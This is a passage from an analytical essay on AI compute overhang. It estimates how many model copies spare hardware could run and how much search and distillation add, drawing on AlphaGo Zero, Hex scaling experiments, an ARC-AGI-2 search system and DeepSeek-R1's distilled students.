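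Improvements in memory can also make the number of copies grow faster than arithmetic capacity. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that between mid-2025 and mid-2026, the capacity of the world's AI chips to run agents grew by a factor of 4.6, while their capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew by a factor of 2.6. The first figure comes from a performance model that assumes 262,000 tokens are already in the cache. According to a Russian account of the finding, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a GB300 achieved only about half the predicted output in a check with a real AI model, Kimi K3.

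### Reasoning and reinforcement learning

One copy of a model doesn't necessarily do as much work as one person. Reasoning models write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and every token in those steps uses hardware. METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete, has tested GPT-5 on software tasks, and Epoch AI estimates that the model typically needs 100,000 to 1 million tokens for a task that takes a person an hour. A copy that writes 50 tokens a second would need between 33 minutes and five and a half hours. At the slow end, replacing one person would take more than five copies, even on tasks that the model can do.

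Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* says that computation per task has risen greatly since reasoning models appeared. It separates two causes that people often conflate: a model may think for longer about the same task, or it may take on a larger task, which would also take a person longer. In the second case, more computation per task does not mean that each copy does less work per hour. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* points out that a developer can spread the cost of training over more users, but not the cost of the steps that a hard task requires, which recurs with every task.

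Many of these models learn to reason through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Writing a token takes 2N operations, and training on it takes another 6N, for a total of 8N. If the developers train on every attempt, the operations spent on this stage would be enough to write four times as many tokens as the model wrote during it, compared with three times as many as it read in ordinary training. If they discard most of the attempts without training on them, the ratio falls towards one.

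How the chips' time is used matters more. Suppose again that writing is a fifth as efficient as training. Writing a token then takes as much chip time as 10N training operations, and learning from it takes 6N. During reinforcement learning, the cluster would spend 10/16 of its time, or about 63%, writing text. When training ends and all the chips switch to writing, they can run only 1.6 times as many copies. A developer that finishes with a long stage of reinforcement learning is therefore already running most of those copies, though of a slightly less capable model. This weakens the case that a huge workforce would appear on the day training ends.

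### A million copies

*We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* (devrandom, 2024) gives the best-known recent version of that picture. An H100, the Nvidia chip that most large developers used at the time, can generate about 2,000 tokens a second with the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3. Meta trained that model on a cluster of about 24,000 GPUs. At that rate, the cluster could generate 48 million tokens a second, enough for 1.2 million copies at 40 tokens a second each. If the same ratios hold for AGI, devrandom argues, its developers will have about a million AGIs as soon as training ends.

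That is about ten times the 116,000 copies in the 90-day example, even though both models trained on 15 trillion tokens. The difference is mainly because the cluster is very large for this model. If each chip sustained 400 trillion operations a second, 24,000 of them could train it in about eight days. According to a footnote in the essay, Meta was still training a 400-billion-parameter model at the time. If output is inversely proportional to model size, the same cluster could run about 210,000 copies of that larger model. A developer that builds AGI would probably train a model that makes full use of its cluster, unlike the smaller Llama 3 model.

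The essay defends the ratio by comparing the amounts of data that people and models learn from. It estimates that a person takes in about 6 × 10¹⁵ bits through the senses in 20 years, while Llama 3's training text contains about 2 × 10¹⁴ bits. The amount of data is the right quantity to compare because the number of copies depends on it, but raw sensory input is a poor guide to how much text a machine needs. The essay concedes that a new method might need a smaller training cluster, which would shrink the overhang. Combining many weaker models might also produce AGI earlier, but each such AGI would need more hardware, so the cluster could run fewer of them.

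The second step in the argument is that the million copies would form a "collective superintelligence", Bostrom's term for a group far more capable than any of its members. Because the copies have identical parameters, each can understand what another has written, and whatever one learns through further training can be passed to all the others more quickly than people can share a skill.

Several people who replied doubted that the copies would combine so well. One thought that being identical could be a disadvantage, since the copies might all have the same weaknesses and blind spots. If a million copies check a proof and tend to overlook the same kind of error, the millionth check adds very little. Groups of people benefit from having members who think differently. In reply, devrandom suggested training some of the copies as specialists, but specialists would no longer have identical parameters,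 so they would lose part of the advantage in sharing what they learn.

This led to a dispute over whether a million copies can learn separately and then pool the results. One commenter objected that training a model on one task tends to make it slightly worse at others, so nobody can simply merge a million separately trained models into one. Another replied that instead of training separately, the copies could send a few hard examples to a central cluster, which would train a single model and send the changes back within hours. Large training runs already combine updates from thousands of machines in much the same way. This answers the objection about merging, but the copies would still share blind spots.

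Another worry was coordination. One commenter said that, so far, a hundred thousand copies of GPT-4 working together did not seem as smart as a hypothetical GPT-7. On this view, a group of copies would behave like a company, which gets far more done than one employee without being much smarter. The evidence was limited to the systems of 2024, and people have since built better ways for agents to work together. But the general point doesn't depend on those systems, because splitting up a task and checking the pieces takes more work as the group grows.

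Extra copies also can't speed up work that has to happen in order. If a tenth of a project consists of steps that each depend on the one before, a million workers can finish it at most ten times faster than one worker. In 2010, Sandberg made a similar point about experiments. A July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *The future of AI* argues that such limits could delay a singularity even after AI systems have automated research and development. The essay accepts that serial tasks need faster thinking rather than more copies, and proposes special chips such as Groq's, which could run a single copy of a 70-billion-parameter model at 300 tokens a second. A commenter replied that the first human-level AI would probably already be using any such speedup, so it wouldn't provide a further jump.

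A commenter also asked why another million minds should matter in a world of 8 billion people. The essay's author answered that the copies could all work on improving AI. The commenter wondered why, if that work was so valuable, far more people weren't already doing it. The small number of people doing it now supports devrandom on this point. Epoch AI puts the combined staff of the leading AI laboratories at around 10,000, not all of them researchers. Even 100,000 useful copies would greatly outnumber them, though the copies would still have to share the chips needed for experiments.

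### The cost of running large models

*Inference cost limits the impact of ever larger models*, written when GPT-3 was OpenAI's largest model, argues that the copies may be too expensive to matter much at first. Writing 750 words with GPT-3 cost 6 cents. If the price grew in proportion to size, the same job would cost $60 with a model a thousand times larger, about what a good human writer charges. To transform the economy quickly, an AI system has to be either much cheaper or much smarter than people. As a rule of thumb, the essay suggests that the copies would have to outnumber humans, which would require building many new supercomputers.

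Part of this case relies on the essay's mistaken claim that just holding GPT-3 in memory takes hundreds of GPUs, when eleven V100s are enough. The essay's author later added a note asking readers to take the argument only as a warning that the cost of inference might become a bottleneck.

Paul Christiano replied that OpenAI's price was a poor guide to the cost of the hardware. Anyone could rent hardware that performs 100 trillion operations a second for well under a dollar an hour. He thought a model that used this much computation and could compete with trained people would be transformative. At a dollar an hour, the computation for 750 words of GPT-3 would cost about a tenth of a cent, roughly a sixtieth of what OpenAI charged.

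To support the figure, he cited Amazon's price of $11.57 an hour for eight A100 chips on a three-year contract. He credited each chip with 624 trillion operations a second, or 430 trillion for each dollar of hourly rent. The chip can reach that speed only when half the numbers in a matrix are zero. Otherwise its peak is half as high, about 215 trillion per dollar of hourly rent, and a program would have to reach a little under half of that to meet his estimate. He also noted that a service that rents chips only as needed would pay about ten times as much.

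The essay's author accepted that Christiano's price was probably more realistic, but still disagreed with him about speed. Christiano expected that a developer with a very expensive model would more likely be paying a thousand times as much to run it at a thousand times human speed. The author doubted this, because larger models already took longer to respond and more chips would not fully solve the problem. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* supports this doubt. When many chips work on the same token, they must keep exchanging results, and the delay in each exchange limits how fast the model can write.

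Christiano's argument is about the price of one copy, while the essay is also about how many copies the world's chips can run. He granted that if such a model appeared immediately, a lack of hardware would slow its effects, though probably not for long. Both sides can be right, because a copy can be cheap compared with a salary even if there aren't enough chips to replace everyone who earns one. Competition for those chips would push the price up, as a shortage has done in 2026.

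### Estimates for the chips of 2025 and 2026

*Counting AGIs* quotes a 2024 forecast by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that the clusters of about 2027 would run millions of copies of a model at 10 to 100 times human speed. The same year, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, suggested perhaps 100 million "human-equivalents". His number relies on the cost per token staying roughly constant while models improve.

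Epoch AI estimated how many people's work GPT-5 could do on the chips that OpenAI was thought to have in 2025. It assumed that OpenAI had the equivalent of 480,000 H100s for inference and that GPT-5 uses 50 to 300 billion parameters for each token. Combined with figures on ChatGPT use, these assumptions gave about 19 trillion tokens a day. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute gets through about 240,000 tokens in eight hours, which would put OpenAI's capacity at 80 million workers. Based on METR's tasks, GPT-5 needs 800,000 to 8 million tokens to do a day's work, which would put it at 2.4 to 24 million. The combined estimate was 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

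These figures apply only to tasks the model can already do. They also depend heavily on what counts as a worker. When Epoch divided OpenAI's computing power by an estimate of what a human brain uses, it got about 100,000 workers. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a personal blog post, estimates 6.8 million for the whole world, slightly fewer than Epoch's other figure for OpenAI alone. One of the post's three methods divides the industry's revenue, about $90 billion a year, by the price of the text one worker would produce. That measures how much work customers pay for, and the chips might be able to do much more.

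The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that the world's stock of AI chips, which is far larger than OpenAI's share, passed the equivalent of 15 million H100s in January 2026. At Epoch's ratio of about 15 workers per H100, that stock would support about 220 million workers if every chip ran a model like GPT-5 and none were used for training. This figure is at least as uncertain as Epoch's original estimate.

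Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate how many chips manufacturers could build from the memory expected to ship between 2025 and 2027, then multiply by the number of agents each chip can run. By this estimate, the chips could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using the most capable models. Running day and night, these agents would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents.

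Many of those chips don't exist yet, and data centres may not be ready for them on time. There may also be too little paid work for them. Li and Bye calculate that if only a fifth of the hardware served customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. The leading developers' revenue would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027, even if it kept growing fivefold every year.

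## How much stronger does a model become when spare hardware is used for search?

A developer with spare chips can use many of them to search for a better answer to a single problem. A program has the model try alternatives and keeps the best one it finds, instead of accepting the model's first answer. Chips used for search are not available to run extra copies of the model on other work.

Board games give the cleanest measurements, because the rules settle which moves are legal and who has won.

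### How AlphaGo Zero searches

AlphaGo Zero's neural network takes a Go position and produces two things: a probability for each move, and a value that estimates who will win. The simplest way to play is to pick the move with the highest probability. AlphaGo Zero instead uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds up a tree of possible future positions, one line of play at a time. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, call each round a simulation. It has three steps:

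1. Selection. Starting from the current position, the program follows moves through the tree until it reaches a position that it hasn't evaluated yet. At each point it takes the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average value of the positions it has found beyond that move so far, and U is a bonus for moves it has rarely tried.
2. Expansion and evaluation. The network evaluates the new position once. The program then adds the legal moves from there to the tree, along with their probabilities.
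3. Backup. The program passes the value back up the line of play, adding one to the visit count of each move on the way and updating each Q.

The bonus is U = c × P × √(visits to all moves from this position) ÷ (1 + visits to this move), where P is the network's probability for the move and c is a constant that controls how much the search explores. Suppose c is 1 and the program has run 100 simulations from some position. Move A has a probability of 0.6, 80 visits and an average value of 0.50, so its total is 0.50 + 0.07 = 0.57. Move B has a probability of only 0.1, but it has only 5 visits and an average value of 0.52, so its total is 0.52 + 0.17 = 0.69. The program therefore looks at B next. If B keeps doing well, it will overtake A despite its low initial probability. When time runs out, the program plays the move with the most visits.

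Silver and colleagues rated the finished network with and without search, giving the searching version five seconds per move on one machine. The network's Elo rating was 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it. The standard Elo formula gives the weaker player an expected score of 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(gap ÷ 400)), which implies the following win rates.

| Opponent | Rating | Games the bare network should win |
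|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 | 1 in 210,000 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 | 1 in 32,000 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol | 3,739 | 1 in 50 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat Fan Hui | 3,144 | 3 in 8 |

The first two rows are only rough estimates because Elo ratings predict poorly across such wide gaps. Still, it is clear enough that the network is slightly weaker than the AlphaGo of 2015 without search, and far stronger than any earlier version with it.

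Gwern estimated that using AlphaGo's whole training cluster for search could add several hundred points. The measured gap of 2,130 points is instead the difference between playing with search and playing without it. In self-play, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations in about 0.4 seconds, so five seconds allows perhaps 20,000, while the bare network makes a single evaluation.

A rough calculation suggests that he was about right. DeepMind generated 29 million games of self-play in 40 days. If a game lasts 200 moves and each search takes 0.4 seconds, the searches would take one machine 73 years, or about 670 machines 40 days. Using all of those machines on one game would double the search a little over nine times. In the chess experiments described earlier, Stockfish gained between 14 and 35 points from each doubling near the top of its range. If Go behaves similarly, the cluster would add roughly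 130 to 330 points.

Even that assumes the machines can divide the work perfectly. Each selection depends on the results of earlier simulations, and AlphaGo Zero evaluates only eight positions at a time. With hundreds of machines, many simulations would have to start before the others had finished. In *Hardware Hedging Scaling Risks*, Gwern writes that search usually spreads well over many machines if it splits into subtrees that don't need to interact and are equally worth exploring. In Go, searching is the only way to find out which subtrees are worth exploring.

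The larger gain of 2,130 points was also visible before training ended, because AlphaGo Zero used search for every move of its training games. DeepMind trained the network to imitate the moves that search selected, which is a form of distillation (covered in the next section).

### Trading training for search

If search can make a weaker network play like a stronger one, a developer could train less and search more. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how much extra search makes up for a given reduction in training.

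He used Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their two sides wins. He chose it partly because changing the size of the board makes the game easier or harder. Using AlphaZero, a general version of AlphaGo Zero's method, he trained about 200 networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 and saved 2,800 snapshots during training. The snapshots then played each other, and the best of them played MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards of this size. Once a network had begun to improve, ten times as much training compute added about 500 Elo points.

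Jones trained all the networks with a search of 64 positions per move. To measure the trade-off, he took snapshots of the 9 × 9 networks and let them search from 1 to 512 positions when they played. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), which re-analyzes his data, points out that the search during training was fixed, so any difference in strength comes entirely from the search at play time.

Each tenfold increase in training compute reduced the search a player needed to play equally well by a factor of about 15, so about 15 times the search can replace ten times the training compute. In general, multiplying search by x improves play as much as multiplying training compute by about x^0.85. A hundredfold increase in search therefore has the same effect as about 50 times the training compute.

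Even at that ratio, search can reduce total computation, because training takes vastly more operations than choosing one move. Jones found that a network with about 500,000 parameters could play perfectly on the 9 × 9 board, using about 500,000 operations per position. Suppose one developer trains such a network with 10¹⁷ operations and searches 32 positions per move, while another trains with 10¹⁶ and searches 480. By Jones's ratio, they play equally well. The second developer saves 9 × 10¹⁶ operations in training and uses an extra 448 × 500,000, or 224 million, on each move, so the saving lasts for about 400 million moves.

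So search takes very little compute when it is used to improve a model's answers to a few questions, but a lot when it is used on all of them. Jones gives the plausible reason that a search only has to find a good move in the position on the board, while training has to prepare the network for every position it might meet. Someone with idle chips can therefore use search to make a model perform on a handful of important problems as though it had been through a much larger training run.

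It is unclear how far the exchange rate applies to anything else. The boards were small because MoHex can't play perfectly on larger ones, and the networks were tiny. Each snapshot's rating also followed an S-shaped curve as the search grew, so more search eventually stops improving a given network. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) studied Connect Four and Pentago. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes Neumann and Gros's results for training compute as similar to Jones's. But when Neumann and Gros extended their curves to AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, both programs fell well below the prediction. They warn that their law may not apply to Go, chess and shogi, which have far larger boards and more possible moves.

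Jones also noticed that a player with twice its opponent's compute wins about two-thirds of the time. Paul Christiano had told him of a toy game with the same property, in which each player draws random numbers in proportion to its compute and the highest number wins. A player with twice its opponent's compute makes two-thirds of the draws, so it has the highest number two-thirds of the time. Jones said the match should be considered a coincidence until someone tests other games. Still, the toy game is a fair description of the simplest way to search with a language model.

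### Asking a language model many times

A program can ask a language model the same question many times, with some randomness in the choice of each token so that the answers differ. It then needs a verifier, anything that can pick out a correct answer, such as tests for a piece of code or a program that checks mathematical proofs.

Suppose each attempt has a probability p of being right, independently of the others. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one is right, called coverage, is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.05, making fifty attempts instead of one raises coverage from 5% to about 92%, using fifty times as much computation. With p = 0.001, fifty attempts give a coverage of only about 5%, and reaching 90% would take about 2,300 attempts.

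The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that attempts are independent. A model that scores 5% on a benchmark might have a 5% chance on every problem, in which case fifty attempts would solve 92% of them. Or it might have a 50% chance on a tenth of the problems and no chance on the rest, in which case it would still score 5% on a single attempt, but fifty attempts would solve only 10%. Real models fall between these two cases. When attempts share a misunderstanding, a second attempt is less likely to succeed after the first has failed, so the formula with an average p always overstates the gain.

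Verifiers make mistakes too. If a verifier accepts every correct answer and 5% of the wrong ones, then out of fifty attempts at p = 0.05 it will accept on average 2.5 right answers and 2.4 wrong ones. A program that picks one of the accepted answers will be right about 51% of the time, instead of the 92% it would reach with a perfect verifier. More attempts won't help, because they add wrong answers about as fast as right ones. If the verifier accepts only 1% of the wrong answers, the program will be right about 80% of the time. Past a certain point, a better verifier therefore improves accuracy more than any number of extra chips.

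Without a verifier, the program can take a vote and return the most common answer. This works well if the wrong answers are scattered. If 5% of the attempts give the right number and the other 95% each give a different wrong one, voting returns the right number. But if 30% give the same wrong number, voting returns that number, and a larger sample only makes this more certain.

Tree search can work on the steps of an argument much as it does on the moves of a game. The program generates several possible next steps, scores them, continues from the best and backs out of dead ends. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right 74% of the time. A complete attempt then succeeds about 5% of the time, as before. If the program can check each step, five tries per step will almost always be enough, and the chance of finishing the whole solution is about 99%. That takes at most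 50 steps of writing, while fifty complete attempts would take 500 steps and succeed less often. However, this method needs a way to check half-finished work. AlphaGo Zero's value estimate provides one in Go, but language models have nothing equally dependable for most subjects.

A developer could also let the model reason for longer in a single chain. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that scores typically level off as reasoning time increases, and a long chain is slow. In parallel reasoning, several chains run at the same time, and the model or a second program compares or combines them at the end. The user waits only for the longest chain and that last step.

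### What the branches can share

Fifty attempts take less than fifty times as much chip time as one, because the chips can process them as a batch, which uses arithmetic units that would otherwise be idle.

The attempts also begin with the same text, which the model has to process only once. It stores the text's keys and values in its cache, where every attempt can read them, and each attempt adds entries only for the tokens it writes itself. Suppose GPT-3 makes fifty attempts that share an opening of 1,500 tokens, and each writes 500 more. Without sharing, the model processes 75,000 tokens of opening text and the caches hold 100,000 tokens, which take up about 470 gigabytes at 4.7 megabytes per token. With sharing, it processes 1,500 tokens of opening text and the cache holds 26,500 tokens, or about 125 gigabytes. Twenty-two V100s have about 350 gigabytes left after loading GPT-3's parameters,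 so they could run all fifty attempts at once only with sharing.

A tree search can reuse even more computation, because two branches that separate at step eight of an argument can share everything up to step seven. However, attempts can share stored values only for text that is identical from the first token, because the values for each token depend on all the tokens before it. Rewording the question at the top of the prompt means recomputing the values for everything after the change, and different models can't share a cache. This is a real drawback, because rewording the question and using different models are good ways to stop attempts from making the same mistake.

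### A search system on ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. A solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first of each pair into the second, and gets two guesses at applying it to a new grid. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system that an independent researcher built on commercial models. It led the official leaderboard in February 2026.

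For each puzzle, Johan Land's system collects up to 29 candidate answers from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. Eight come from models that read the grids as text, ten from models that look at a picture of them, and eleven from models that write a program to carry out the puzzle's rule. If the early candidates agree, the system stops to save money. Otherwise, three copies of GPT-5.2 each read all the candidates and the reasoning behind them, then rank the best two. The system submits the two answers with the most points from these rankings.

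| System | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Best entry in the 2025 competition | 24% | $0.20 |
| GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting | 52.9% | $1.90 |
| Poetiq's refinement system, using Gemini 3 Pro | 54.0% | $30.57 |
| Land's system | 72.9% | $38.99 |
| Panel of people | 100% | $17.00 |

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports the competition score, which was measured on a different set of hidden puzzles. Land's system scored 20 percentage points higher than GPT-5.2 alone but cost about 20 times as much. GPT-5.2 cost about $3.60 per puzzle solved, while each additional puzzle solved through search cost about $185. Some of that money was wasted because OpenAI's service was unreliable at the time and the system had to keep repeating requests. On the public puzzles, Land measured a score of 76.1% at $19.69 per puzzle. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of search, because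 8 of the 29 candidates came from other companies' models. Each score comes from a single run, and Land had tuned the system on the public puzzles.

The public run shows more about where the gains came from. It had 167 test grids, and at least one candidate was right for 144 of them. Voting would have solved 120. The judges solved seven more, plus one for which they combined parts of several wrong answers into a correct one. For another 17 grids, the system generated a correct answer but discarded it.

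It also shows that real attempts are far from independent. If every candidate had an independent 30% chance of being right, all 29 would fail on about one puzzle in 30,000. Among the 130 grids for which Land generated the full set, they all failed on 22. These were the harder grids, but errors are correlated precisely because some grids are harder for every attempt. On one of the puzzles where the judges picked the right answer, twelve candidates had agreed on one wrong answer, eight had agreed on another, and only one was right. On a different puzzle, the first eight candidates all made the same simplifying assumption, so the system stopped early with the wrong answer.

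Variety helped, because the correct candidates came only from the programs for seven grids, only from the pictures for six and only from the text for two. Land also found that detailed instructions about how to reason worsened results on hard puzzles, apparently because they made every attempt take the same approach.

Land notes that single models released after his system's submission in December 2025 had already narrowed the gap with it at a fraction of the cost. He expects stronger models to raise the score of a system like his too, but he expects its lead over the best single model inside it to shrink.

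### Where search fails

A program can test a proposed rule on the example pairs in ARC-AGI-2, but this check is imperfect because a rule can fit every pair and still fail on the test grid. In one puzzle, the examples show water flowing downward, and the test grid adds walls that block it. Most of the candidates followed a rule that ignored the walls, which fit the examples but gave the wrong answer. The judges had only the same examples to go on and favored those candidates. For a business plan or a research proposal, there may be no examples to test against, and the only check is another model's opinion. Searching harder can then make the results worse. If the program keeps the highest-scoring answer, trying more answers makes it more likely to find one that scores well because of a flaw in the scoring.

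Long tasks are hard to solve by repeated attempts, even with a perfect check, if the check comes only at the end. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes 20 steps in a row about 12% of the time, so a few dozen attempts will probably include a success. It completes 200 steps in a row less than once in a billion attempts. Many of the puzzles that none of Land's candidates solved seemed to need long chains of reasoning in which each step depended on the last. Land tried splitting the work into stages, which could have helped in principle, but the handovers confused the models and the attempts became more alike.

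Today's clusters are well suited to search because thousands of GPUs can follow separate branches. Gwern describes a scenario, to which he gives a probability of less than 25%, in which AI training becomes highly serial and each small step can't start until the previous one finishes. One copy of the model might keep a few dozen or a hundred GPUs busy, and adding more would only slow it down. The rest of a million-GPU data centre would be useless for that run, so a large stock of chips would be a much smaller overhang than it looks.

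Search also can't find an answer that the model never proposes. If p is zero, coverage is zero for any k. This hardly arises in Go, because AlphaGo Zero's tree includes every legal move, and in its training games the program adds random noise to the probabilities so that it may try any of them. A language model can't list every possible next paragraph, so the search is limited to the ones the model writes. If the right idea has a probability of one in a billion, the program will need about a billion answers to find it. With GPT-3 and 500 tokens per answer, generating that many for a single question would take more than half as much arithmetic as training the model did.

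## How far can a large model be distilled into cheap small ones?

Distillation trains a small student model to imitate a larger teacher, so the same chips can run more copies. If a student could do everything its teacher does at a hundredth of the size, the ratio in Gwern's list of gains, a cluster with room for 100,000 copies of the teacher could run about 10 million copies of the student.

### What the student learns

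A label in ordinary training data gives only the right answer, while a trained network also gives a probability to every wrong one. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean argued in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) that these probabilities contain much of what the network has learned. For example, a network will rarely mistake a picture of a BMW for a garbage truck, but it is far less likely to mistake it for a carrot. A student network trained on these probabilities can learn which things look alike. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) points out that if two answers both get a high probability, the picture probably lies close to the boundary between them.

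A good teacher usually gives its top answer a probability so close to 1 that the other probabilities are almost zero and barely affect the student's training. Hinton and his co-authors solved this problem with a number called the temperature, T. A network gives each answer a score, z, then converts the scores into probabilities with the formula p = exp(z/T) ÷ (the sum of exp(z/T) over all answers). T is normally 1, and raising it brings the probabilities closer together without changing their order.

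Suppose the teacher's scores for BMW, garbage truck and carrot are 10, 4 and 0, and the student's are 10, 2 and 2. The student has the right answer but rates the truck and the carrot as equally unlikely.

| Answer | Teacher at T = 1 | Teacher at T = 4 | Student at T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | 99.75% | 76.6% | 78.7% |
| Garbage truck | 0.25% | 17.1% | 10.7% |
| Carrot | 0.005% | 6.3% | 10.7% |

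Training adjusts the student to reduce a loss, −T² × Σ p ln q, where p is the teacher's probability for an answer, q is the student's, and the sum is over all answers. The loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities match. At T = 4 the student's loss is 11.32 and the lowest possible value is 10.88, a gap of 0.44. At T = 1 the gap is only 0.003, so the student's mistake would barely affect its training. Softer probabilities produce smaller adjustments, and the factor T² compensates for this. Without it, the adjustments would count for too little beside a second loss term that many developers add for the correct label.

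In a test on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network learned to match the large one's probabilities at a temperature of 20, it made 74 errors. In another run, the researchers removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. After they adjusted one number that had made it answer "3" too rarely, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test.

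The teacher in the digit experiment was only about twice the student's size. A teacher can also be several models together, or one model that uses more computation per answer. Hinton and colleagues averaged the predictions of ten speech-recognition models of the same design, which raised accuracy from 58.9% to 61.1%. A single model of the same design, distilled from the ten, reached 60.8%, keeping most of the gain with a tenth of the computation. AlphaGo Zero's training is similar, with the network plus search as the teacher and the network alone as the student, though the finished network was still far weaker without search.

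### Distilling a language model

For a language model, the possible answers are all the tokens that could come next. Developers can distil one in three ways.

As in the BMW example, the student can learn to match the teacher's probabilities, here for every possible next token at every position in a text. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, a 2025 study from Apple, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues got their best students at a temperature of 1, probably because many tokens can plausibly continue a sentence, so the probabilities are already spread out.

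They can instead have the teacher write text and train the student on it in the ordinary way. A forum post, *Thoughts on knowledge distillation*, objects that this throws away potentially valuable information. With the scores above, a teacher answering at T = 1 would say "carrot" about once in 22,000 tries, so a student would need an enormous number of samples to learn how unlikely that answer is. But this method needs only the teacher's text, which anyone with access to the model can collect. The text can also include the kind of long reasoning chains that people rarely write down.

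Either method trains the student to continue text that it didn't write, but in use it has to continue its own text, including its mistakes. A student that departs from what the teacher would write on 1% of tokens has less than a 1% chance of writing 500 tokens without a departure, and its training contained no examples of how to recover. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher grades each token by the probability the teacher would have given it. Gwern's *‘knowledge distillation’ directory* compares this to DAgger, an imitation learning method in which an expert corrects the learner's own attempts. The teacher only has to read the text, which chips do much more efficiently than writing, but the student has to write new text throughout its training.

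### The Switch Transformer's students

In *Switch Transformers* (2021), Google researchers distilled mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, into an ordinary model with 223 million parameters. They scored each model on how well it predicts text, and scores closer to zero are better. An ordinary model of the same size trained without distillation scored −1.636. The last column shows how much of the mixture-of-experts model's advantage over that score the distilled model kept.

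| Teacher's parameters | Student's relative size | Teacher's score | Student's score | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion | 20% | −1.505 | −1.587 | 37% |
| 3.8 billion | 6% | −1.444 | −1.579 | 30% |
| 7.4 billion | 3% | −1.432 | −1.582 | 27% |
| 14.7 billion | 1.5% | −1.427 | −1.578 | 28% |

People who believe in a large overhang find it remarkable that a student almost 99% smaller than its teacher can keep more than a quarter of the teacher's gain over an ordinary small model. Sceptics give more weight to the first row, where a student a fifth of the teacher's size lost most of that gain.

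The scores support the sceptics' view. All four students scored almost the same, and a teacher 13 times larger improved the student's score by only 0.009. The 99% compression therefore mostly reflects how large the teacher was. The student also needs as much arithmetic as the teacher, about 124 billion operations per sequence of text. It uses much less memory, and memory can limit how many copies can run, but it is not a hundred times cheaper to run.

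A better test would be to distil a mixture-of-experts model into a smaller one of the same kind, which the researchers left for future work. Their results also depended heavily on how the student was trained. Plain distillation from the 3.8-billion-parameter teacher kept only 3% of the gain. Starting the student with parameters copied from the parts of the teacher that every token uses raised this to 20%, and mixing the teacher's probabilities with the correct answers raised it to 29%. The copied parameters gave no benefit without distillation.

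### DeepSeek-R1's students

Distillation works much better for some kinds of reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained to reason, largely through reinforcement learning. It has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek used it to generate 800,000 samples, then trained six smaller existing models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on them. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved on the first attempt. It includes OpenAI's GPT-4o, which does not write out long reasoning, for comparison.

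| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME 2024 (competition maths) | MATH-500 (easier maths) | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Llama student | 70 billion | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
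| Llama student | 8 billion | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4o | – | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The smallest student needs about 1/25 as much arithmetic as its teacher and has about 1/450 as many parameters. It beat GPT-4o on both maths tests, but solved only about a third as many AIME problems and a quarter as many programming problems as its teacher. It scored 33.8% on GPQA Diamond, where guessing among the four options would score 25%.

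The larger students save less arithmetic than their sizes suggest. Unlike the teacher, they use all their parameters for every token, so the 32-billion-parameter student needs nearly as much arithmetic as the teacher, and the 70-billion-parameter one needs almost twice as much. They do fit into far less memory. The best compromise is probably the 14-billion-parameter student, which needs a bit over a third of the teacher's arithmetic and scored about 10 points lower than the teacher on AIME.

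DeepSeek also tried to produce a small reasoning model without a teacher, by applying reinforcement learning directly to a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. That model solved 47.0% of the AIME problems, compared with 72.6% for the distilled student of the same size. Reinforcement learning can only reward good attempts that the model makes, and a small model probably makes fewer of them, whereas the teacher's text supplies them from the start. DeepSeek did no reinforcement learning on the students after distillation, although it expected this could improve them substantially.

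### Apple's scaling laws

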